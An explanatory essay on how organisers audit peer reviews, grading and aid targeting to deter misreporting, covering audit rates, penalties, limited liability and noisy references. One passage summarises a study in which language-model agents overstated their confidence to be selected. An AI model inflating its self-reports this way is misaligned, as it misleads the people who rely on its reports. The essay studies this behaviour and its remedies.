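# Auditing peer evaluations to deter misreporting

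## Why reviewers misreport and what an audit changes

In peer evaluation, the people competing for a prize, a grade or a grant also judge one another. Online courses with thousands of students use it to mark assignments, conferences to choose papers, firms to decide promotions, and aid programmes to find the poorest households in a village. Organisers use it because peers often know things that an outsider would have to pay to find out. But a judge with a stake in the result may lie, or may not bother to look. One answer is auditing, in which the organiser checks a sample of the judgements against more trustworthy ones and ties a reward or penalty to the result. The theory comes from game theory and from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to do what the designer wants. Here, a reviewer is anyone who judges a peer, and a report is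 the grade, ranking or nomination that the reviewer submits.

*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, a survey by Olckers and Walsh (2022), gives a small example of the problem. Ann, Ben and Cat must award a prize to one of themselves. Each may nominate the others but not themselves. Whoever gets the most nominations wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Ann nominates both Ben and Cat, and Ben nominates Cat. Cat thinks Ben deserves a nomination too, but if she gives him one, they tie at two each and she wins only half the time. If she doesn't, she wins two to one. The ban on self-nomination doesn't remove her incentive to misreport. Her gain from misreporting, meaning how much more she can expect to win with a false report than a true one if nobody checks, is half the value of the prize.

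The same arithmetic works in large groups. *PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) describes a conference that averages each paper's scores and accepts the top few. A reviewer who has submitted a paper can't change its score, but she can lower the score it needs to be accepted by giving zero to the papers she reviews. Computer scientists call this torpedo reviewing and have documented it at real conferences.

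### Rivals, friends and effort

The best-documented motive for misreporting is beating a rival. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) had students print, seal and hand-address letters, then count the output of seven peers and rate its quality. When these reports decided who got a bonus, students undercounted their peers' letters and marked down the quality. They did this more through the quality ratings, where lying is less obvious. Competing for the bonus raised effort only where such sabotage was absent.

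How much people lie seems to depend on how the organiser hands out the prize. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, found that competition made reviews more unfair and reviewers less likely to agree. In Olckers and Walsh's account of the experiment, participants gave direct competitors lower scores when the winners split the prize, but scored them much like anyone else when every winner got the same prize and the number of winners was unlimited. An organiser who can afford prizes like that may not need to deter reviewers from marking down competitors.

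The pattern is subtler outside the laboratory. In *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019) studied 7,778 ratings at a Chinese professional services firm, where promotion required a place in the top half of one's rank within the department as well as objective qualifications such as tenure. On a ten-point scale, colleagues of a different rank rated people who had met the objective requirements about 0.17 points higher than those who had not. Colleagues of the same rank, competing for the same promotions, rated them about 0.33 points lower. Yet same-rank colleagues rated qualified people only about 0.06 points below what other raters gave them, and rated unqualified people 0.44 points above. Most of the distortion therefore came from overrating people who posed no threat. When promotion depends on relative rank, this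 hurts stronger rivals as effectively as underrating them, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it may also hide the bias against them.

Reviewers also favour their friends. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) asked 1,345 small-business owners in the Indian city of Amravati to rank the members of their own neighbourhood group, usually five people. They told half of them that the rankings would influence who received grants of 100 dollars. In that half, the correlation between the rankings and people's actual circumstances was 30 to 34 percent lower, and respondents ranked family members and close friends higher. Some of the distortion may have been charitable, since the rule favoured the better-off and respondents may have wanted the money to go to the needy, but charity would not explain why they favoured relatives. A replication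 by Masetto and Ubfal, *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

Another motive is to avoid the effort cost, which is the time and trouble of reading an essay properly. A reviewer who skips the reading can still submit a number. Evidence on this motive is thinner, because a careless report and an honest mistake look alike. The best hint comes from the half of the Amravati sample with no grant at stake. When Hussam and colleagues promised these people money for truthful answers, the accuracy of their reports about others roughly doubled. They couldn't win a grant by lying, so the payments may have made them think harder rather than answer more honestly. But people favoured family to some extent even without a grant at stake, so the payments may have reduced that bias instead.

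### Taking away the motive, or paying for the truth

Olckers and Walsh sort the remedies into impartial rules, audits, and rewards for truthful reports, and an organiser can combine them. Most of the theory concerns impartial rules, under which a reviewer's report cannot affect that reviewer's own outcome. The simplest version splits the competitors into two groups, lets each group choose a winner from the other, and tosses a coin to decide between the two winners. Cat's report then helps choose the other group's winner but can't change her own chance of winning.

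The two-group rule wastes information because the organiser never uses what people know about members of their own group. Alon and colleagues, whose result Olckers and Walsh report, proved that it picks someone with, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular candidate. Better rules raise that to a half, and no impartial rule can guarantee more if people are free to nominate nobody. To see why, suppose Ann and Ben are the only participants and nominate each other. One of them, say Ann, wins at most half the time. If Ann withdraws her nomination of Ben, impartiality means that her own chance of winning cannot change. She therefore still wins at most half the time, although she is now the only candidate with any nominations.

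A bigger problem is that impartiality doesn't stop Cat from misreporting to help her cousin. It removes her reason to lie for the prize but gives her no reason to tell the truth, because every report gives her the same chance of winning. Some models handle this by assuming that people are honest when honesty has no downside for them. That seems reasonable when the reviewer already knows the answer, but it fails when finding the answer takes an evening of reading.

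Lyon and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose a false report can never raise a reviewer's own chance of selection, whatever the reviewer believes and whatever the others say. If X and Y are any two reports that could each be someone's honest opinion, Y can't do better when X is the honest one, and X can't do better when Y is. So X and Y must give the same chance, and so must every other report, including one chosen at random. Since reading takes effort, a reviewer who cares only about being selected will skip it and report at random. If the organiser wants effort as well as honesty, the rule needs some information besides the reviews themselves.

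One way to deter misreporting is to pay reviewers according to how their reports relate to one another. The crude version pays them for agreeing with the consensus. Lyon and colleagues object that a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw in a proof, and suspects that the others have missed it, then does better to keep quiet. Peer prediction is a more careful family of methods that also scores reports against each other, without needing a trusted evaluation. In the version that Hussam and colleagues used, each person ranked the group and predicted how the others would rank it, and a formula scored both answers. With grants at stake, the payments roughly doubled the accuracy of what people reported about others when they answered in private, but did not improve what they reported about themselves. The researchers told participants that truthful people would earn more on average but never explained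 the formula, so the result shows that people respond to that promise, but not how they would behave after learning how the formula works.

### Checking against something better

In an audit, the organiser gets the extra information from outside the group by comparing a report with a reference, which is a trusted or second evaluation of the same item. Many papers call this a spot check. In an earlier version of *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had such a reference for their letters, because an independent auditor rated the quality of the work. The reviewer who spotted the flawed proof would welcome an audit, since a competent referee would support her against the consensus.

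Audits need something to check against. A course instructor can re-mark an essay, and an aid agency can send a surveyor to count a family's assets. Nobody can audit an opinion about which social media accounts are interesting, because a reviewer can always reply that the report was sincere. In between are cases where everyone in a village agrees on who is neediest but the agency has no way of measuring need. In Amravati, surveyors could check a household's assets by looking at them. But Hussam and colleagues most wanted to know how much extra profit each owner would make from a grant, which they could estimate only as an average over many people. They couldn't audit an individual report on that question, which is a large part of why they turned to peer prediction.

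Checking also has to cost more than asking. If it didn't, the organiser could evaluate every item directly and do without the reviewers.

An instructor might audit peer grading in a course as follows. Before marking starts, the instructor announces that each student will grade five essays out of 100, that each report has a one-in-ten chance of being checked (the audit rate), and that a student whose mark differs from the instructor's by more than ten points will lose a bonus. After the students submit their marks, the instructor selects reports at random and re-marks those essays without looking at the students' marks. Suppose one student gave a rival's essay 55 and the instructor gives it 78. The gap is 23 points, so the student loses the bonus.

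The instructor did not have to work out why the mark was wrong. Spite towards a rival, a favour to a friend and a number typed in without reading can all produce a gap, so a single check can address all three motives, whereas an impartial rule deals with one. But because the check doesn't distinguish between causes, it also produces false penalties. A student who read the essay carefully and misjudged it loses the bonus, as does one who got it right when the instructor got it wrong. Honest errors are too common in peer grading for organisers to ignore. The check also misses some lazy students, since a guess at a typical mark will sometimes fall within the ten-point margin.

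### Two neighbours and two kinds of guarantee

How well an audit deters misreporting depends partly on what triggers it. Olckers and Walsh describe a scheme by Rai for poverty aid in which the agency investigates only when neighbours contradict each other. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two neighbouring households are both well off. Each reports either that both are rich, which is true, or that both are poor. If both say "poor", each collects 100 in aid unless a survey exposes them. If the reports differ, neither gets aid. If a survey finds that a household made a false report, that household gets no aid and pays a fine of 300.

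The table shows what one household can expect from each of its choices under two policies. Under the first, the agency surveys a pair only when the reports disagree. Under the second, it ignores the reports and surveys half of all pairs at random.

| What the neighbour does | Honest report, either policy | False report, survey on disagreement | False report, random survey of half |
|---|---|---|---|
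| Tells the truth | 0 | −300 | −150 |
| Lies | 0 | +100 | −100 |

With random surveys, a household does better to be honest whether or not its neighbour lies. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for a reviewer whatever the other reviewers do. This holds only if the expected fine outweighs the expected gain from lying, so it fails if the fine or the audit rate is too low.

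When the agency surveys only on disagreement, a household does best to make the same choice as its neighbour, whether that is honesty or lying, so neither choice is dominant. Honest reporting by both households is still an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer gains by changing its choice alone, because a household that switched to lying would trigger the survey and pay 300. But lying by both is also an equilibrium, and it leaves each household 100 better off than if both had told the truth. Peer prediction offers the same assurance, weaker than dominance, that honest reporting earns the most when the others report honestly too.

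Surveying only when reports disagree gives a weaker assurance than surveying at random, but it costs less. If everyone tells the truth and neighbours know each other's circumstances, the agency never has to send out a surveyor. An agency that surveys at random has to visit half of all pairs for as long as the programme runs, however honest the reports are.

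## Setting the audit rate, the penalty and the budget

An organiser who decides to audit has to choose how often to check reports and how much a reviewer loses when a check finds a mismatch. Both depend on what a lie is worth. Suppose for now that the reviewer already knows how good the item is, so that effort cost doesn't come into it and she only has to decide whether to tell the truth. Let

- g be her gain from misreporting,
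- p be the audit rate,
- F be the penalty,
- d be the chance that an audit of a false report leads to the penalty, and
- f be the chance that an audit of an honest report leads to a false penalty.

If she is honest, she expects to lose pfF. If she lies, she expects to gain g and lose pdF. Honesty pays when the extra penalty she risks by lying is at least as large as the gain:

p(d − f)F ≥ g

Suppose a reviewer gains 10 by lying, the penalty is 50, and audits penalise 80 percent of false reports and 10 percent of honest ones. When audited, a liar loses 40 on average and an honest reviewer loses 5. The difference is 35, so the organiser has to audit at least 10/35 of the reports, or about 28.6 percent, to remove the gain from lying.

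How strongly audits deter lying depends on the gap between d, the chance that an audit penalises a liar, and f, the chance that it penalises an honest reviewer. If f rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and d stays the same, the required audit rate rises from 0.286 to 0.4. If d and f were equal, no audit rate or penalty would be enough.

There is also a minimum penalty. Even an organiser who audits every report needs F to be at least g/(d − f), which is 14.3 here. Below that, lying pays at any audit rate. Above it, the organiser can trade a larger penalty for fewer audits:

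| Penalty | Minimum audit rate | False penalties per 1,000 honest reports | Honest reviewer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 | 1 | 100 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 0.714 | 71 | 1.43 |
| 50 | 0.286 | 29 | 1.43 |
| 143 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.43 |
| 1,429 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.43 |

The last column is constant because pF equals g/(d − f) at the minimum audit rate, so the honest reviewer's expected loss is gf/(d − f) whichever combination of p and F the organiser chooses. Only more accurate audits or a smaller gain from lying will reduce this loss.

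The organiser rarely knows g, and it depends on what other reviewers do. Cat's lie was worth half the prize only because Ben would otherwise have tied with her. If Ben had been far behind, the lie would have gained her nothing. To make honesty a dominant strategy, the organiser has to plan for the largest gain that any combination of other reports could produce, which can require a large penalty. With the grading course's one-in-ten audit rate and the same d and f, the penalty has to be 14.3 times the gain, so Cat would have to risk losing about seven times the value of the prize.

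So far we have assumed that a liar keeps the gain even when an audit catches the lie. An organiser who audits before announcing the results can remove that gain by replacing every audited report with the reference. A liar then gains only if the report isn't audited, and the minimum audit rate falls to g/(g + (d − f)F), or 0.222 with the same numbers. There is also no longer a minimum penalty, because auditing every report would remove the gain even without one.

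*Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) applies this version to a government that commits in advance to checking a report with a fixed probability, using audits that make no errors. It also requires honesty to beat lying by a safety margin, m, which makes the minimum audit rate (g + m)/(g + F). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, that is 0.167 without a margin and 0.25 with a margin of 5. If the government has underestimated the gain by less than the margin, honesty is still the better choice. This works only if the government can collect the fine and people believe it will carry out the audits it announces.

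### Rare audits and large penalties

Audits cost money and threatening a larger penalty costs little, so the bottom row of the table looks like the least expensive choice. Becker (1968) made the general argument about criminals in *Crime and Punishment*. If offenders are risk neutral (they care only about the average outcome), halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of crimes unchanged and saves money on police and courts. This step can be repeated until the chance of conviction is close to zero and the punishment is enormous. The argument is even stronger for offenders who dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin deters them more than a large chance of a small fine with the same average loss.

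Becker thought this might help explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture. Police forces visibly cost money, while a harsher sentence seems to cost nothing. But he also gave several reasons why the best policy might be less extreme.

One is that offenders may like risk. Becker cited estimates for seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the size of the punishment, as his theory predicts for people who like risk. Lowering the chance of conviction in exchange for a harsher punishment would then increase crime. Another is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. An instructor who has threatened to fail students over a single mismatched grade will probably feel the same reluctance. Students may guess this, and they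 are deterred by the penalty they expect the instructor to impose.

Becker also considered how unequally punishment treats people who did the same thing. The rarer the punishment, the heavier it is for the offenders who receive it, while the others receive none. He measured this inequality by the standard deviation of the punishment divided by its average, which equals √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of punishment. The ratio is zero if every offender is punished, about 1.6 if p is 0.286 and about 10 if p is 0.01.

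These objections all concern the guilty. Becker sought to minimise a loss that includes the damage from crime and the costs of catching and punishing offenders, but not the harm from wrongful convictions. In peer evaluation, wrongful penalties may matter more than any of the losses he included.

In the bottom row of the table, a reviewer loses 1,429 on one honest report in a thousand, as punishment for a lie that would have gained them 10. The average loss is still 1.43, but few people would volunteer to review on those terms, and those who dislike risk would leave first. Rare, heavy penalties deter liars well because people are risk-averse, but they frighten honest people for the same reason.

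*The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1989) considers acts that society would like to stop altogether but can't afford to. People who still commit them bear the risk of a fine, and that risk counts as a loss even though they are guilty. It may therefore be worth deterring more of them than the harm from the acts alone would justify.

The kind of penalty also matters. Becker pointed out that a fine moves money from one person to another, whereas prison hurts the prisoner and also costs everyone else money. Withholding a reviewer's bonus is like a fine, but rejecting a good paper because its author reviewed badly is more like prison, because readers also lose the paper.

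### When the penalty has a ceiling

The main practical obstacle to Becker's scheme is that few organisers of peer evaluation can fine anybody. They usually work under limited liability, so they can withhold a reviewer's reward but can't take anything more. If the reward is worth less than g/(d − f), even auditing every report won't make honesty the better choice for the reviewer, unless the audits also correct the result.

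In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) worked out what an organiser should do in a related case, where several candidates compete for one prize and each makes a claim about their own merit. The organiser later learns the winner's true merit and can destroy a fraction c of the prize's value if the winner lied. For instance, a development agency can bar a dishonest partner from future grants but may not recover the money already spent.

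If the organiser gives the prize to the highest claim, everyone claims the maximum. A weak candidate almost never wins by telling the truth, but has a chance by claiming the maximum, and a winner who is caught still keeps part of the prize after the penalty. Once weak candidates exaggerate, middling ones have to do the same to compete, and then strong ones do too. All the claims are then equal, so the organiser has to choose at random, even though it punishes every lie it finds.

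To prevent this, the organiser has to give weak candidates some chance of winning. A liar gets the best candidate's chance but keeps only a fraction 1 − c of the prize, so the weakest candidate has reason to be honest only if their chance is at least 1 − c times the best candidate's. With few candidates, the best rule is an auction with a floor and a ceiling on claims, in which the highest claim wins and a random draw breaks ties. With many candidates, the best rule is a lottery in which the organiser shortlists everyone who claims to be above a threshold, along with a random fraction of the others, and draws the winner from the list.

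This considerably lowers the winner's average merit. Suppose merit is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty takes three quarters of the prize. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's formula then gives the winner an average merit of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a random draw. Three candidates are enough to reach that average, and adding more doesn't raise it, even though the best of three thousand would be very close to 1. With more candidates, each weak candidate is less likely to win, so the organiser has to cut the strong candidates' chances in proportion.

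Checking claims before awarding the prize avoids part of the problem, because the organiser doesn't need to hold back the best candidates. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk contrast their model with one by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, in which the organiser pays to verify the highest claim first and gives a liar nothing.

The candidates in these models describe themselves, not each other, but an organiser of peer evaluation who can't raise F can also lower g by making each report matter less to the outcome. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) studies people who claim shares of a fixed sum. It shows that, with two possible claim sizes and error-free audits, constrained equal awards leaves the smallest gain from exaggerating and so needs the fewest audits on average. This rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claim. Suppose the sum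 is 100, one person claims 80, and the other is entitled to 40 but could also claim 80. Exaggerating raises the second person's share from 40 to 50 under this rule, but from 33 to 50 if the organiser divides the money in proportion to claims.

Removing the limit on winners seems to have worked similarly in the art exhibition experiment. But an organiser who makes reports matter less also makes less use of what honest reviewers know.

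### The cheapest bonus

Under limited liability, a larger penalty costs the organiser money, because the organiser must offer a larger bonus and pay it to everyone who keeps it. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) credits Border and Sobel with choosing payments and audit probabilities together in 1987, for people who under-report their wealth. The following calculation for a reviewer's bonus is original to this text and uses only the deterrence condition.

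Let B be the bonus and k the cost of an audit. The reviewer gets the bonus unless an audit finds a mismatch. If everyone is honest, the organiser's expected cost per reviewer is

kp + B(1 − pf)

The organiser wants the lowest cost at which honesty still pays, so p(d − f)B = g, and p = g/((d − f)B). Substituting this for p turns the cost into

kg/((d − f)B) + B − gf/(d − f)

The first term is the cost of audits, which falls as the bonus rises. The second is the bonus itself. The third is what the organiser saves through false penalties, and it is fixed. The total is lowest when the first two terms are equal, which gives

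B = √(kg/(d − f)) and p = √(g/(k(d − f)))

With the earlier numbers and an audit cost of 40, the best bonus is 23.9, the audit rate is 0.60 and the cost is 46.4 per reviewer. A bonus of 50 would cut the audit rate to 0.286 but raise the cost to 60. The organiser therefore saves money by auditing more and offering a smaller bonus, which is the opposite of Becker's advice. If audits cost four times as much, the best bonus doubles and the audit rate halves. If each audit costs less than 14.3, the organiser should audit everything and offer a bonus of 14.3.

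In this example, if each item has one reviewer, evaluating every item directly without reviewers costs only 40, which is less than the bonus scheme. The scheme becomes cheaper only when an audit costs more than about 54. At 160 per audit, the scheme costs about 94 per reviewer. It also compares better if one reference can check several reviewers of the same item, or if the bonus costs the organiser less than it is worth to the reviewer. For example, an instructor can give course credit at no cost, limited mainly by how much of the final grade it seems reasonable to put at stake.

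Small mistakes in choosing the bonus hardly matter, as long as the organiser adjusts the audit rate to match. A bonus of 30 with an audit rate of 0.476 costs 47.6. Underestimating the gain from lying is much worse. If lying is worth 11 and the organiser planned for 10, every reviewer in this example does better to lie. Planning for 12 costs 50.7 per reviewer, about 9 percent more than planning for 10, which seems a worthwhile precaution.

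### A fixed number of audits

Some organisers can't add more audits even if they have the money, because they have only a few trained staff and a deadline. Suppose there are 1,000 reports, a penalty of 50 and time for 200 audits. If the audits are spread evenly, each report has a 0.2 chance of being audited, and lying adds 7 to the expected penalty. If every lie gains the reporter 10, nobody is deterred.

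The organiser would do better to pick 700 reports at random, announce which ones they are, and spend all 200 audits on those. This gives them an audit rate of 0.286, just enough to make honesty worthwhile, although the other 300 reviewers know that they can lie safely. If many lies are worth less than 7, spreading the audits evenly might still be better. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) describes a similar abrupt change in behaviour at a threshold budget. Below it, everyone claims to be the highest type, and the organiser can do no better than spend all the audits on those claims.

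*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) combines a fixed number of audits with limited liability. In one example, a regulator gives carbon permits to firms but can audit only some of the firms. A firm that makes a small request gets a standard amount and isn't audited. Firms that make larger requests go into a pool for random audits, at rates that depend on the request. An audited firm gets what it asked for if its request was honest and nothing if it wasn't. A firm in the pool that isn't audited gets less than it asked for.

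Cutting the unaudited requests makes lying less profitable without using more audits. It also makes honest firms prefer to be audited. Brzustowski and Erlanson acknowledge that this may look unfair, since equally honest firms receive different amounts by luck.

### Two payment rules

A reviewer's bonus can work in the same way. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, define an audit scheme by two payments, one for reports that the organiser checks and one for reports that it doesn't. When the payment for an unchecked report is a constant, they call the scheme peer-insensitive, because what other reviewers say doesn't affect the payment. Two simple schemes of this kind are

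- "paid unless an audit finds a mismatch", in which an unaudited reviewer gets the full bonus, and
- "paid only when audited and matching", in which an unaudited reviewer gets nothing.

The reward for honesty is the same under both, because p(d − f)B is the difference between what an honest reviewer and a liar can expect from the bonus. The cost is very different. With a bonus of 50, an audit rate of 0.286 and audits at 40 each:

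| Payment rule | Honest reviewer expects | Liar expects, including the gain of 10 | Organiser's cost per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid unless an audit finds a mismatch | 48.6 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| Paid only when audited and matching | 12.9 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

The "paid only when audited and matching" scheme costs 24.3, compared with 40 for evaluating everything directly. Becker's argument also applies here, with rewards in place of punishments. The expected bonus payment stays at 12.9 however the organiser trades off the audit rate p against the bonus B, so the cheapest scheme audits almost nobody and pays a very large bonus to those who pass. At an audit rate of 0.01, the bonus is 1,429 and the total cost is 13.3 per reviewer.

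Limited liability doesn't rule this out, but risk aversion makes it less effective. To a risk-averse reviewer, a fine of 1,429 is more than a hundred times as bad as a fine of 14.3, but a prize of 1,429 is less than a hundred times as good as a prize of 14.3. Rare, large penalties therefore deter her more than the formula implies, and rare, large bonuses deter her less. At that audit rate, more than 99 percent of honest reviewers would also get nothing for their work.

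### Dividing the payment by the audit rate

Organisers often want to reward a report for how close it is to the reference, not just for whether it matches. They can extend the rule "paid only when audited and matching" by scoring each audited report and paying the score divided by the audit rate, p. If a report scores 10 and p is 0.2, the organiser pays 50 when it audits the report and nothing otherwise. The average payment is still 10, so a risk-neutral reviewer has the same incentives as if the organiser audited every report.

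Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, used this method on AI agents built from large language models. Six agents each offered a contribution and reported how confident they were that it was relevant, and the system selected the two most confident. The agents' reported confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they learned that selection brought a benefit than when they received a neutral request. Of the agents that should have fallen below the cutoff, 95.8 percent reported enough confidence to cross it.

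Adding a score for accuracy reduced the exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed the cutoff. The score was one minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome, so overstating one's confidence by 0.1 lowered it by only 0.01 on average, while selection was worth 1. Any penalty that shrinks as the lie gets smaller has this weakness near a cutoff, where a tiny lie can secure the full reward. A fixed penalty is also weak there because a tiny lie is hard to distinguish from an honest error in an audit, which puts d close to f.

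Zhou and colleagues used a payment rule that takes away the gain. It subtracts the benefit of selection, charges each selected agent for the value of whatever it displaced, and adds audited payments divided by the audit rate. With a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report, only 0.8 percent of agents crossed the cutoff. But the rule needs an accurate figure for the benefit. In simulations with agents that maximised their payoffs exactly, a 5 percent error in that figure cut the share of rounds with the correct selection from 100 percent to 46.5 percent.

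The payments also varied much more as audits became rarer. At an audit rate of 0.1, their variance was 15.4 times its full-audit level in one task and 30.1 times in the other. The increase can exceed tenfold because rare audits add variation even when every report deserves the same score. A payment that would always be 1 under full auditing has no variance, but at a rate of 0.1 it becomes 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. At that rate, the system audited none of the six agents in about 53 percent of rounds, so nobody received an audited payment. Zhou and colleagues held the reports fixed while they varied the audit rate, so they measured the added risk but not how agents would respond to it.

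## Choosing what the reports are checked against

d and f depend largely on the reference. A liar escapes when the reference happens to agree with the lie, and an honest reviewer is penalised when the reference is wrong. The reference can come from an expert, a second ordinary reviewer, an item whose correct grade the organiser already knows, or a later outcome such as a paper's citations. All four contain errors. The organiser can usually compensate for random errors by auditing more, but if reviewers can predict the errors, an audit may reward reviewers who repeat them.

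### How noise weakens an audit

Suppose every item is either good or poor, the reviewer knows which, and the organiser penalises any report that differs from the reference. A reference that is right 80 percent of the time contradicts 80 percent of lies and 20 percent of honest reports, so d is 0.8 and f is 0.2. With a gain from lying of 10 and a penalty of 50, as before:

| How often the reference is right | d | f | Minimum audit rate | False penalties per 1,000 honest reports |
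|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 67 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 150 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 400 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | No rate is enough | – |

Even a reference that is wrong three times in ten can make honest reporting the better choice, because an honest report is still more likely to match it than a lie is. A less accurate reference mainly harms honest reviewers. From the 90 percent row to the 70 percent row, the audit rate doubles, but false penalties rise sixfold.

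One remedy that adds little work is to get a second, independent reference whenever the first contradicts the report, and to penalise the reviewer only if both contradict it. With references that are right 80 percent of the time, this catches 64 percent of audited lies (d) and penalises 4 percent of audited honest reports (f). The gap between d and f is still 0.6, so the audit rate stays at 0.333, but false penalties fall from 67 to 13 per 1,000 honest reports. If everyone is honest, only a fifth of audits need a second reference.

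With numerical marks, noise in the reference need not weaken the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the squared gap between the report and the reference. A reviewer thinks an essay deserves 70, and the instructor's marks scatter around the same value with a standard deviation of 8. Reporting 70 gives an average squared gap of 64, and reporting 60 gives 164. The noise adds 64 to both, so misreporting raises the average penalty by as much as it would with a perfect reference. This is why *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* can assume that teaching assistants' evaluations are noisy, as long as they are unbiased. If the instructor marks 5 points too low on average, the reviewer gets the lowest average penalty by reporting 65.

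### How often two evaluations agree

The best measurements of this noise come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 percent. It also estimates that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share.

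Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers. Each paper went to two committees of reviewers and chairs, and the organisers didn't tell either committee about the other. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 percent, compared with the 35.1 percent expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

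The organisers later showed some of the chairs what the other committee had written. In 48 percent of the answers, the chairs called the paper borderline, in 45 percent they stood by their own decision, and in 7 percent they preferred the other committee's. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or earlier work similar to the paper that the other had missed. In those cases, an audit that used the less careful committee as its reference would have penalised the more careful one.

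Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) describes the two NeurIPS studies as the only direct measurements. It uses public scores to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers at ICLR, a similar conference, between 2017 and 2025. That estimate may be too low, because the same method gave 21.9 percent for NeurIPS 2021, when the actual figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6 percent.

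Individual reviews are noisier than committee decisions. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two first-round readings of the same ICLR paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. Until at least 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but the papers had become harder to tell apart because fewer of them got clearly high scores. A reference can therefore become less useful even if the people providing it are as careful as ever.

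An audit can have a tolerable overall disagreement rate but a much higher one for rare grades. Two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23 percent of papers in 2021. When one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9 percent of the time, but when one accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 percent of the time. If the organisers had penalised every mismatch, a committee that liked a paper would have slightly lowered its risk of a penalty by rejecting it, because NeurIPS rejects most papers.

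The payment rule in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* corrects for this. It pays one unit if a report matches the reference for the same item, and subtracts one if the reviewer's report on a randomly chosen item matches the reference for a different item. A reviewer who always says "reject" then earns nothing on average. With the 2021 figures, a committee that liked a paper would gain 0.27 on average by accepting it and lose 0.27 by rejecting it.

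### When the referee shares the reviewers' bias

Agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that would agree perfectly but be wrong, because both choose papers by counting each paper's references.

Discussion can also produce agreement. Arbuzov and colleagues found that in 2025 the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after the authors replied and the reviewers conferred. Some of that increase may reflect what reviewers learned from the replies. But the two NeurIPS committees disagreed about as much at the end as at the start, which suggests that an organiser should collect the reference before the referee sees or discusses any reports.

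Shared bias does more damage than noise because it can reverse the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the referee is too easily impressed by good prose and rates a well-written essay with a broken argument "good" 70 percent of the time. A reviewer who spots the flaw and honestly reports "poor" will contradict the referee 70 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of the time if she lies and reports "good". For this essay, d − f is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so more audits or a larger penalty only give her a stronger reason to report what she expects the referee to say instead of what she believes.

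The average gap can still look good. If one essay in ten is like this and the gap is 0.8 for the rest, the overall gap is 0.68. Reviewers might not notice the bias at first, and until they do, it would cause false penalties without changing what they report. But they'll probably learn about it from the audit results.

A referee who relies on superficial features also removes students' reason to read carefully. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* gives an essay's length, formatting and grammar as examples, all of which a student can judge at a glance. Audits reward careful reading only if it helps students predict the reference better than these features do, and by enough to make up for the extra effort.

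These problems matter for AI evaluations, which are tempting references because they cost so little. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews of journal articles were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) found that a single language model's scores for conference papers agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did. But different models' errors were two to four times as correlated with each other as human reviewers' errors were, and eight models together scored papers only as well as two or three people. So using a second model to confirm a mismatch would prevent fewer false penalties than the calculation above implies.

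A reviewer can also predict an AI referee's evaluation by asking a similar model. Bans don't reliably prevent this. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey of reviewers at ICML, another machine learning conference. Among respondents whom the conference had forbidden to use language models, 22.5 percent said they had used one.

### Experts, second reviewers and known answers

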